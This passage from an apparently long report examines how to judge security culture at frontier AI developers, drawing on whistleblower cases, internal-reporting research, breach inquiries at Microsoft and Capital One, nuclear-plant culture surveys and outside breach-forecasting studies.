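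If OpenAI was retaliating, its leaders were cutting themselves off from people who could tell them about weaknesses in the security of its model weights, and a lack of complaints since then is little evidence that security is good. If it was simply enforcing its rules, the dismissal is a modestly good sign for security, because a developer has to keep secrets and some employees will always think their own exceptions to the rules are harmless. If it was doing both, OpenAI may have become better at stopping leaks but less likely to hear about its own weaknesses.

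Even fair enforcement would have protected OpenAI less than it appears to. Aschenbrenner shared his document from his company email account and didn't try to hide it, so investigators could easily find it. A spy would be more careful. If the five people who spoke to Reuters are right, OpenAI punished him for sending one document to three researchers when anyone with access to its main code repository could read about many of its projects. Fear of dismissal restrains honest employees far more than it restrains someone recruited by a foreign government. Narrower access to the code would restrain both without making anyone afraid to write to the board.

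A company that punishes every leak can look well run from outside. A reviewer who hears of dismissals for leaking should compare how many security warnings reached the board in the year before and the year after. A fall in leaks is good news, but if warnings also fell while the weaknesses remained, the company has probably frightened staff out of reporting problems.

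## Does the treatment of staff who raise concerns predict security?

No study seems to have tested directly whether companies that discourage staff from raising concerns lose more secrets. OpenAI's disputes with its researchers show only how a developer might discourage warnings. The nearest evidence comes from internal reports at ordinary American companies, where more reports tended to accompany less legal trouble, and from a few cases in which staff say they warned their employer about weak security.

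### Why people keep quiet

Engineers often find weaknesses before managers or auditors do, because they work with the systems every day. Suppose an engineer notices that a shared password gives access to her company's model weights. Reporting it will take an afternoon and may annoy the colleague who set the password. She can't know how her manager will react, so she thinks of what happened to the last person who raised a concern.

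Suppose that 50 engineers each notice one weakness a year and 40 of them report it. The company fires someone who took a security complaint to the board, and the next year only 10 engineers report what they find. Managers are now unaware of 40 weaknesses instead of 10, and they could mistake their shorter list of open problems for progress.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company staff who raise concerns, has interviewed current and former insiders. *AI Companies*, its call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many did not know or understand their employer's reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their work life harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI gives no figures for these answers, and people who distrust their employer are probably more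 willing to talk to such a group.

The fear of retaliation for reporting internally has some basis. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. About 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, compared with 95 percent of those who suffered retaliation. These figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would suffer retaliation about six times as often as those who did not, but the true ratio could be quite different. Some gap is likely, because managers can't retaliate against whistleblowers they don't know about.

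### More complaints, fewer lawsuits

The best quantitative evidence on internal reporting comes from *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), which analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in both. In 2018, Stubben and Welch reported that an increase of one standard deviation in the use of the reporting system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

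The number of reports a company receives depends on both how many problems it has and how willing staff are to report them. If a company has 100 problems and its staff report 60 percent of them, it receives 60 reports. Another company with 200 problems, of which staff report 10 percent, receives 20 and appears to have a third as many problems. If differences in the number of problems mattered most, companies with many reports should have had more lawsuits. They had fewer, so differences in willingness to report, or in how managers used the reports, probably mattered more. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, interpret a high count as a sign that managers are trying to address problems early.

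In an article on the website of NAVEX Global (2018), which sells reporting systems, the researchers said that many leadership teams had a "goal" of zero reports. A company can get zero reports by not telling its staff that the reporting system exists.

Companies that used their complaint systems more were also older and more profitable, and may have been better run in other ways, so the study does not prove that complaints prevent lawsuits. As with early spending on security, this limitation matters less to a reviewer, who only needs the indicator to be informative.

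A more serious limitation is that fines and lawsuits do not measure security. The reports covered matters such as harassment, stolen assets and manipulated accounts. People who suffer harassment know about it and can sue, whereas a developer may never learn that someone has copied its weights. Complaints can also reduce lawsuits without fixing anything, because an employee who gets a fair hearing may decide not to sue. An attacker can still use an exposed server if the company listened to the person who reported it but did not secure it.

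Security staff also tend to report flaws through channels other than an ethics hotline. An engineer who finds a badly configured server normally tells the team that runs it. A developer could therefore have a busy hotline and a long queue of neglected security reports. Still, a count of internal security complaints near zero is a bad sign at a company with thousands of engineers, and a high count is a mildly good one, particularly if the developer can show what it repaired as a result.

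### Four warnings and what followed

In 2016 Andrew Harris, an engineer at Microsoft, found a flaw in the software that customers' staff used to reach all their programs with a single logon. An intruder who already controlled a customer's own login server could forge proof of identity and enter its cloud accounts as any user. Harris warned Microsoft several times between 2016 and 2020, according to CRN's *Microsoft Dismissed Warning About Flaw Later Exploited During SolarWinds Attacks*. His temporary fix meant turning off the single logon, one of Microsoft's most popular features. He told ProPublica that the company did not act, and he left in frustration in August 2020.

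Within months, US officials confirmed that Russian state hackers had used the flaw to take data from federal agencies. ProPublica's *The Big Story* (2024) reports Harris's explanation that Microsoft had feared losing government business. It also quotes the company's president, Brad Smith, who told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had exploited no vulnerability in any Microsoft product. Harris and Smith disagree partly over whether a weakness counts as a vulnerability if an attacker must already be inside the network. Harris's fix would not have kept the hackers out, since many of them entered through a tampered update from another software company, SolarWinds. But it would have made it harder for them to reach the cloud accounts from there.

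Staff at Capital One, an American bank, warned internal auditors and senior executives that the security team was too small and was neglecting routine work, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues*. About a third of the team left in 2018, according to American Banker. Gizmodo reported that the bank had also bought software to help detect break-ins more than a year earlier but had not installed it.

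In 2019 a hacker broke into Capital One through a misconfigured firewall and took data on up to 106 million people. Checking the firewalls was the security team's job, so the breach matches the warnings fairly closely. The bank confirmed to Banking Dive that it had moved its CISO, Michael Johnson, to an advisory post. Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020) reports that the US Treasury Department fined the bank for careless security. Capital One replied that controls it already had in place had helped it secure the data and the authorities catch the hacker quickly.

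The staff spoke to reporters after the breach, when they had a strong incentive to remember their warnings as clear and specific. The departures are better evidence because anyone with access to the bank's personnel records could have counted them in 2018.

Twitter hired the well-known hacker Peiter Zatko to run its security in November 2020 and fired him in January 2022. In a complaint to federal agencies that July, he alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to live systems and user data, that about half of its servers ran outdated software, and that executives had misled the board. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and ineffective leadership, and called his account inaccurate.

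Later events do not settle who was right. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which shows that giving staff too much access was a real danger. But he spied in 2014 and 2015, long before Zatko arrived. Also in August 2022, Twitter confirmed that someone had collected users' details through a flaw introduced in June 2021. Outsiders could exploit that flaw, so it provides little evidence about staff access, and it appeared while Zatko was in charge of security. A security chief who reports weaknesses is also describing his own department, and may want to show that others were to blame.

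Attaullah Baig, who describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He says Meta ignored his repeated warnings and fired him over them, while Meta cited poor performance. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) dates the firing to February 2025, less than two months after he told Mark Zuckerberg that he had gone to the SEC. CyberScoop gives the date as April 11, perhaps because he remained on the payroll until then.

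Schneier's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* reports the complaint's allegation that by 2024 hackers were taking over the WhatsApp accounts of as many as 400,000 users a day and locking them out. Meta could check that figure against its records, but outsiders cannot. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 without prejudice, so Baig could file again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). The judge ruled on whether the law protected Baig's reports and did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure.

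Later attacks matched staff warnings in two cases, Microsoft and Capital One. Neither company is known to have fired anyone for speaking up, but both ignored the people who raised concerns, and some of those people left. American Banker reported that at least a dozen more experienced security staff left Capital One after the breach, many of them frustrated that executives had not fully dealt with the lapses they had reported. The two people who lost their jobs, Zatko and Baig, gave warnings that no later event has clearly confirmed. A reviewer who looks only for retaliation would therefore miss the stronger cases. Resignations by frustrated security staff may be at least as useful a sign.

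### Warnings that never become public

Four famous cases can't show how often an ignored warning leads to a breach. Suppose staff at many companies give 1,000 warnings, of which 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. Managers act on 500 of the correct warnings and prevent any harm. They ignore the other 100, of which 10 lead to breaches, and reporters discover the earlier warning in five of those cases. The public then knows of only five warnings, all of them correct, ignored and followed by a breach. It doesn't know about the 500 correct warnings that managers acted on, the 90 they ignored without a breach, or the 400 that were wrong.

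Lawsuits and formal complaints distort the record in a different way. They usually become public because someone lost a job, whether or not that person's warning was right. Companies rarely publish enough detail to show whether it was, sometimes for good security reasons.

An absence of cases is no more informative. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, found no public record of whistleblower or retaliation incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and scored their whistleblowing policies 0, 0 and 0.5 out of 10. Their staff may have had nothing to report or been afraid to speak up, or journalists may not have looked for cases.

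A reviewer with access to internal records can avoid much of this problem by sampling old warnings before finding out what came of them. The sample would include false alarms and successful repairs, as well as any disasters.

### What AI developers promise their staff

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published whistleblowing policies by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence. The institute scored the policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI partly on the companies' answers to its survey.

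| Developer | Whistleblowing policy | Score out of 10 | Agreements not to criticize the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public, for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | 5.7 | Renounced them in severance agreements in July 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Not public, though Google's code of conduct is | 5.6 | Scored 9 out of 10 for exempting safety reports |
| OpenAI | Public | 5.4 | No longer makes staff sign one to keep vested shares |
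| Meta | Not public | 4.7 | Has enforced one against a former director |
| xAI | Not public | 1.0 | Scored 0 for exempting safety reports |

OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns from three pages to 13 in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the company now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30. It also checks on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case. AIWI considered the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, but found no route of appeal and no information on how well the system works.

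Anthropic's policy is narrower. Under the version it published in December 2025, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and reports about him go to the company's president. Kaplan is also the chief science officer, so an engineer who thinks researchers have too much access to model weights would be complaining to the executive responsible for research. Anthropic did promise to monitor compliance with the policy, including through external reviews.

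The Future of Life Institute's index scores are a rough guide. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous reporting, which lets investigators question a person whose name they don't know, although AIWI had listed that feature as a strength of OpenAI's earlier policy. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all received full marks for protecting people who report poor cybersecurity, so a reviewer can't use this item to choose among them. All nine companies in the index scored zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work and for monitoring retaliation during the year after an investigation.

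A company can also have a good policy and still treat staff poorly. Meta received full marks for listing and prohibiting forms of retaliation, yet it obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. OpenAI's three dismissals in autumn 2026 came less than nine months after it published the longer policy. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats those dismissals as a warning against self-regulation.

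Exit agreements matter because people often speak more freely once they have left. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage.

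Confidentiality agreements remain, and they are a particular problem for people with security concerns. OpenAI prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects (OpenAI, 2026). An employee can criticize a rushed launch in general terms, but it is much harder to persuade an outsider that the weights are badly protected without describing how the company stores them, which it has good reason to keep secret.

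### Where the law protects safety reports but not security ones

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees who report that their developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues describe the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

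SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law probably protects a security engineer who guards the weights, but perhaps not a researcher who notices a shared password. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who may use its anonymous channel for reporting such risks, which AIWI takes as a sign that the company interprets eligibility broadly.

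Legal protection also depends on the kind of weakness an employee reports. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights. If the framework promises two-person approval and the developer doesn't apply it, an eligible employee who reports this is reporting a violation of the law. If the framework doesn't mention the weakness, the employee would have to argue that it could lead to a catastrophe. That would be difficult for a flaw that exposes customers' conversations, and probably also for a badly protected code repository like the one that worried OpenAI's staff.

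Federal law has similar gaps. According to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, the court found that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects whistleblowers at listed companies, did not cover Baig's security reports because they were unrelated to internal accounting controls. The Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect an engineer who tells only her manager.

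The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could protect someone who warns that a foreign state could steal a model, because it covers "substantial and specific" dangers to national security as well as to public health and safety. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, extending them to contractors. Congress does not appear to have passed either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups were still asking Senate leaders to consider whistleblower protections.

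Employees in the European Union may be better protected. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, EU whistleblower rules may already cover some AI-related reports about information security, and from August 2026 they also cover reports of violations of the EU's AI Act.

In the United States, an engineer who reports an ordinary security weakness often has to rely on her employer's promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that such promises usually create no enforceable rights, because standard American employment contracts let a company dismiss people at will. Colleagues' trust in the promise will depend largely on how the company has treated people who relied on it before.

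## Can staff surveys and official inquiries measure security culture?

A reviewer could use a staff survey to find out whether employees trust their employer's promises, even before anything has gone wrong. In other industries, however, survey scores predict performance only weakly. Official inquiries usually start after a breach, and investigators infer the company's culture from the decisions that led to it. Inquiries produce more detailed evidence than surveys, but about very few companies.

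### How to build a security questionnaire

The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q), developed by Australian researchers, contains 63 statements about everyday security. Employees mark how far they agree with each one. For every topic, the statements cover what employees know about the rules, what they think of them, and what they say they do. These can differ, since an employee who knows a rule may still disagree with it and break it. On passwords, for example, separate statements cover whether staff are allowed to share their work password with colleagues, whether sharing is a bad idea even when a colleague asks, and whether the employee does it.

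Researchers have to check that such a questionnaire is reliable, meaning that the same person gets a similar score a few weeks later. McCormac, Calic and colleagues tested the HAIS-Q for this and for whether people answered related statements consistently. They also tried three over-claiming items, which help identify people who exaggerate. Such an item might mention a security rule that doesn't exist, and anyone who claims to follow it is probably exaggerating elsewhere too.

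The scores also have to match real behavior. In *The Development of the Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q)* (2013), Parsons, McCormac and colleagues found that among 500 Australian employees, attitudes to the rules explained far more of their self-reported behavior than knowledge of the rules did. This suggests that training may achieve little if it only teaches the rules. But employees reported both their attitudes and their behavior on the same form, so anyone who wanted to look careful could score well on both.

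Parsons, Calic and colleagues (2017) ran a better test. They gave the questionnaire to 112 university students who also took part in a laboratory experiment on phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people. Students with higher questionnaire scores did better in the experiment. The experiment measured actual behavior, but spotting a fake email in a laboratory is very different from refusing a colleague access to model weights just before a launch.

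The HAIS-Q measures individuals' awareness, which is only part of a culture. The two approvers who signed in four minutes without reading might use strong passwords and know every rule. To detect their problem, a survey would have to include questions about what happens to people who delay a launch.

### Survey scores at American nuclear plants

Safety researchers can count outcomes more easily than security researchers can, because staff at a plant notice an injury or an emergency shutdown. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a 2010 survey of staff at 63 American nuclear power sites, 97 percent of those operating. It compared each site's average survey score with its safety record in 2010 and 2011.

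The researchers started with 110 statements taken from nuclear guidance, earlier surveys and industry experts. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to respond, and nearly half did. Using half of the responses, they worked out which statements people tended to answer alike. They dropped 50 statements, including confusing and repetitive ones, and used the other half of the responses to confirm that the remaining 60 fell into nine groups. They also checked that colleagues at the same site tended to agree, since a culture has to be shared.

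Most of the statements were about the site rather than the respondent. One was that nuclear safety takes priority over production goals there. An AI developer could easily adapt it by replacing "nuclear safety" with "security" and "production goals" with "launch dates".

| Measure of performance | Correlation with survey score, same year | Next year | Variation unexplained in the better year |
|---|---|---|---|
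| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 | 86% |
| Inspection findings that point to wider problems | −0.39 | −0.20 (could be chance) | 85% |
| Rate of human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (could be chance) | 87% |
| Concerns that staff took to the regulator | −0.21 (could be chance) | −0.36 | 87% |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 | 80% |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (could be chance) | −0.25 (could be chance) | 94% |

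A correlation of −1 would mean that problems fell in a straight line as scores rose, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in problems between sites that the scores account for. Even the strongest correlation in the table leaves 80 percent of that variation unexplained.

As a rough guide, suppose a reviewer ranks the sites by survey score and divides them in half. With a correlation of −0.37, about 62 percent of the low-scoring sites would also be in the half with more emergency shutdowns, compared with 50 percent if scores and shutdowns were unrelated. The survey is therefore useful, but it is a weak basis for a decision about any one site.

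Morrow and colleagues found that the links were generally stronger within the same year. For the overall score, however, the difference was small. That score had statistically significant correlations with six of the 11 performance measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, who need to predict what a company will do next.

The least useful statements were about respondents' own sense of responsibility. Nearly everyone agreed that they were responsible for raising safety concerns (the average answer was 6.5 out of 7), so these answers hardly distinguished one site from another. Statements about whether staff question and report problems were much more useful. At sites that scored poorly on these, more people tended to take concerns to the regulator, both in the same year (a correlation of −0.41) and in the next (−0.48). This is compatible with Stubben and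 Welch's finding that more internal reports go with fewer lawsuits, because people who go to a regulator may have stopped trusting the internal channels.

### Does a poor climate come before injuries or after them?

Staff may rate a site's culture poorly because it has just had an accident. If so, a survey adds little to the accident record. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined earlier studies of safety climate, meaning employees' perceptions of their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices. For groups of workers, climate had a correlation of −0.29 with past injuries and −0.24 with later injuries. The second correlation leaves about 94 percent of the variation in later injuries unexplained.

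Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict safety climate better than climate predicts injuries. The difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, because each figure rests on only ten or eleven results and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Each probably affects the other, since carelessness leads to injuries and injuries change what people think of their workplace.

The most dependable predictor of later injuries was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety (−0.30). A few questions about managers may therefore be as useful as a long survey. Predictions also weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is probably a poor guide.

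Some survey questions that seem to be about culture instead measure the danger staff face. Many safety surveys include questions about how dangerous the job is, but firefighting is dangerous however well a fire department manages it. Similarly, when an AI developer's staff say that foreign spies are likely to target the company, they are describing the threat, not the company's response to it.

Injury counts are also incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline. The problem is worse for stolen model weights. Employees can't lower their ratings over a theft they don't know about, so a developer whose weights have already been stolen could still get excellent survey scores.

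### The IAEA's four methods

To assess nuclear security culture, the IAEA recommends combining a survey with interviews, document review and observation. A team of staff from different departments, ideally with some outside help at first, gets senior managers to support the assessment and then draws up a plan. The team collects and analyzes the data, sorts the results into red, yellow and green, and helps managers write an action plan. The agency prefers colors to precise scores, which it thinks could mislead.

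| Method | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Anonymous criticism from many people, and comparisons between groups and over time | Respondents get tired or misread statements, and the answers seldom explain themselves |
| Interviews | Follow-up questions, and examples of what people have seen | People hold back if they doubt that their answers will stay confidential |
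| Document review | Evidence of what managers intended, and of incidents that keep recurring | It takes a lot of work, and managers may withhold secret documents |
| Observation | Evidence of what people do, for instance in drills and meetings | People behave differently when somebody is watching |

In one of the agency's worked examples, many employees disagree with the statement that security is a clearly recognized value in their organization. The team considers several possible reasons, including poor training, a low budget and a promotion policy that ignores security. It uses interviews, documents and discussions with managers to narrow these down to two: messages from management are not reaching everyone, and security performance does not count toward promotion. The survey exposed a problem but not its causes, and managers who saw only the survey might have spent money on more training.

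The IAEA also advises comparing security staff with other staff, who may think of security as somebody else's job. At an AI developer, a large gap between the security team's answers and the researchers' would probably be more informative than the company-wide average.

Combining methods makes sense because a manager who can coach staff for a survey would find it harder to also fake years of incident records. But the IAEA presents this approach as guidance and does not show that sites with better assessment results have fewer thefts.

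### How an old key led to a verdict on Microsoft's culture

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email accounts at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof of identity for almost any account on the company's email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that included private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate".

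The Board based this conclusion on specific decisions. The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. But in 2021 the company stopped replacing such keys altogether after a major outage linked to its manual replacement process. It had automated the process for business accounts but not for consumer accounts, which this key served, and had no alarm to warn staff about old keys. A separate flaw also allowed the consumer key to be used to access business accounts.

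Any company could make one of these mistakes. The Cyber Safety Review Board treated the halt in key replacement as evidence of Microsoft's priorities, because the company had removed the risk of another outage but left the security risk in place. The board then looked at other large cloud companies. Google, for instance, had automated key replacement where possible and kept records of the credentials it issued, which helped it recognize forgeries. Google had redesigned its systems after a 2009 attack by a group linked to the same hackers, and Microsoft could have learned from that attack too.

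The Board also considered how Microsoft behaved after the intrusion began. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, using detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. It soon realized that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, and told the Board so in November. It did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions and after telling the Board that the errors were "not material".

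The Board accepted that any one of these failings "might be understandable" and based its conclusion on the pattern. Some of its seven grounds are stronger than others. The halt in key replacement and the slow correction are good evidence of culture, because in each case Microsoft put something else ahead of security or candor. The Board also listed the importance of Microsoft's products, which is a reason to hold the company to a high standard but isn't evidence of how its staff behaved. Another ground was a Russian intrusion that the Board had not investigated.

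The Board also quoted a 2002 email in which Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates told all staff to choose security over new features. In Schein's terms this was an espoused value, and the later decisions suggested that the company no longer acted on it. The Board does not seem to have surveyed Microsoft's staff, but Andrew Harris's account of his ignored warnings, which became public a few months after the Board's report, supports its conclusion with evidence from inside the company.

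In the Cyber Safety Review Board's Microsoft inquiry, as in the Equifax inquiry, investigators could establish who had known what and when, which a survey can't do. The Board had no power to compel testimony, but Microsoft cooperated fully. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, and it is unclear who would run a similar inquiry if someone stole a frontier model's weights.

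### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the Board was still at work. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* reports that Microsoft then appointed deputy CISOs for all its engineering divisions, made security part of every employee's annual review, and linked senior leaders' pay to security. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (April 2025), the effort was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months.

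These figures show that the company took the criticism seriously, but not that its culture had improved. A technical result is more informative. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) reports that one secure software kit was validating about 90 percent of the tokens that prove identity in Microsoft's business system. The Board had criticized the company for using many tools to do this.

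In November 2025 Microsoft also reported that its engineers' sentiment about security had improved by nine points since early 2024. The figure is hard to interpret without the questions, the response rate and the starting score. Engineers whose annual reviews cover security also have a reason to sound enthusiastic about it.

### Excellent science and poor security

In June 1999 a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, reported on the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Officials suspected that China had obtained secrets about American warheads. *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* praised the laboratories' research but found a deep-rooted disregard for security, and sometimes hostility to it, both in the laboratories and at the Department of Energy, which oversaw them.

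Rudman's panel, like the Cyber Safety Review Board, based its judgment on a pattern of events. Critics had been warning the department for two decades, and its attempts at reform had repeatedly failed to last. The panel concluded that the department could not reform itself and recommended giving the weapons work to a more independent agency. Congress then created the National Nuclear Security Administration, which began work in 2000. The reorganization did not change people's habits within a few months. That year Los Alamos, one of the laboratories, lost track of two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data, which later turned up behind a photocopier.

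AI developers also employ gifted scientists who benefit from open discussion and may see security controls as obstacles. The Rudman report shows that a reviewer shouldn't take brilliant research as a sign of good security, though it isn't evidence that AI researchers are careless. The IAEA likewise warns against assuming that a site has a security culture because it performs well in other respects.

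### Hindsight in inquiries

Investigators know that a disaster happened, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Halting key replacement after an outage may have looked sensible in 2021, but leaving the old key active for two more years is harder to defend.

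Investigators also tend to study only companies that have suffered a breach. Suppose 80 of 100 large companies have neglected an old key, and hackers break into four of the 100. An inquiry into those four would probably find neglected keys at at least three, even if the keys had nothing to do with the breaches. The investigators would need to look at some of the other 96 companies to find out whether neglect was unusual.

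The Cyber Safety Review Board's comparison with other cloud companies partly answers this objection. However, the Board learned about their practices largely from the companies themselves, which had an interest in looking better than Microsoft. A stricter test would be to give experts the records of several companies up to 2021, without saying which one hackers later broke into, and ask them to rank the companies' security.

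### Surveys that decide whether work goes ahead

Staff may answer a survey differently when the result could stop their own project. Suppose a developer may begin a large training run only if its security culture scores at least 5.5 out of 7. Of its 200 respondents, 140 honestly give it a 6 and 60 give it a 3, for an average of 5.1. If half of the critics give it a 6 instead, the average rises to 5.55 and the run can begin, although the company's security has not changed.

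The critics might do this because they own shares, because a manager has hinted at the desired answer, or because they don't want to let their colleagues down. Employees who oppose the run for other reasons could also mark the company down. The nuclear survey's results presumably had much smaller consequences, so its correlations may not hold for this kind of survey.

This objection rules out setting a pass mark for survey scores, but a reviewer can still use a survey to decide where to look. If one research team reports far more pressure to skip checks than the others do, the reviewer could start with that team's access logs. Staff may also find it harder to slant their answers about specific events, such as whether anyone has asked them to approve a request without reading it, than about how much the company values security.

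### Surveys at AI developers

No frontier developer appears to have published a staff survey of its security culture, and no outside researcher seems to have conducted one. Some developers may survey their staff privately. AIWI's interviews with insiders are perhaps the closest equivalent, but they were about reporting systems.

Even with full cooperation from the companies, such a survey would be hard to validate. Morrow and colleagues compared 63 sites. With only five developers, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to reach about 0.88 before a standard test could distinguish it from chance. There are also almost no known thefts to serve as outcomes. Nuclear researchers face a similar shortage of accidents, so they count smaller events such as emergency shutdowns. A developer could similarly compare its own teams on events such as failed phishing tests or access that nobody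 withdrew after a project ended.

Survey answers would be difficult to keep anonymous. If only 15 people run the systems that hold the model weights, their manager could probably guess who wrote a critical comment. A reviewer most needs to hear from those 15 people, but their answers would barely affect the average in a survey of several thousand employees.

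## How do outside assessments of AI developers compare with what has gone wrong?

Researchers have predicted breaches using only information about organizations' computers that was visible on the internet. This is the best evidence that outsiders can tell badly defended organizations from well-defended ones. Nobody has made such forecasts for frontier AI developers, but several groups have rated them, and some thefts, leaks and break-ins have become public.

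### Reading a network from outside

The strongest attempt to forecast security incidents from the outside is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015), which used 258 measurements of each organization's network. Five measured poor management, such as the share of the organization's website certificates that browsers would not trust. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of its internet addresses on public blacklists for sending spam, hosting phishing pages or scanning other networks. A further 72 summarized those counts, including how long periods of high counts lasted and how often they recurred. The last was the size of the network.

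The researchers matched these measurements with more than 1,000 reported incidents from mid-2013 to the end of 2014. They used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their results into a risk score. They trained it on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones. It flagged about 90 percent of the organizations that went on to report an incident and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the others. With a stricter setting, those rates were 88 percent and 4 percent. For the largest set of incidents, the forecasts worked about as well a year ahead as a month ahead.

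The most useful finding for judging culture is that the duration and recurrence of bad spells influenced the forecast about twice as much as their severity did. When the researchers tried each group of measurements alone, the summaries of behavior over time predicted best and the signs of poor management worst. The researchers suggest that an organization's people and processes are good predictors because they change slowly. A reviewer may therefore learn more from how long a developer leaves a problem unfixed than from the fact that it had one.

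Liu and colleagues also checked five of the biggest breaches of 2014. With an alarm threshold of 0.85 out of 1, the program would have flagged four of them and missed the retailer Target, which scored 0.84. The score they showed for the bank JPMorgan Chase belonged to a company that hosted some of its systems.

### What a 90 percent success rate means

These rates look less impressive once we allow for how few organizations suffer a breach. The table applies them to 10,000 companies.

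| Companies breached in a year | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged company suffers a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 900 | 50% |

The middle row is closest to the breach rates in the hospital and board studies, between one and two a year per hundred organizations. In that row, about 92 percent of flagged companies have no breach that year. The flag is still informative, because only about 0.1 percent of unflagged companies have one. An insurer with thousands of customers could make good use of the flag, but it would be a poor reason for a regulator to punish one company.

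The imbalance was far greater in the study's own data, which had fewer than 1,000 victims among about 2.9 million networks. Flagging 10 percent of the rest would produce about 290,000 false alarms. Liu and colleagues point out that a program that labeled every network safe would be more than 99 percent accurate but useless. Some of the false alarms were probably real breaches that nobody reported.

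Frontier AI developers attract more attackers than most companies, so a row with more breaches may suit them better. But the forecasts were for different kinds of incident. The researchers left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, and did not aim to predict attacks with geopolitical motives. In their largest database, more than half the incidents were attacks on web applications, and only 16 of roughly 700 were espionage.

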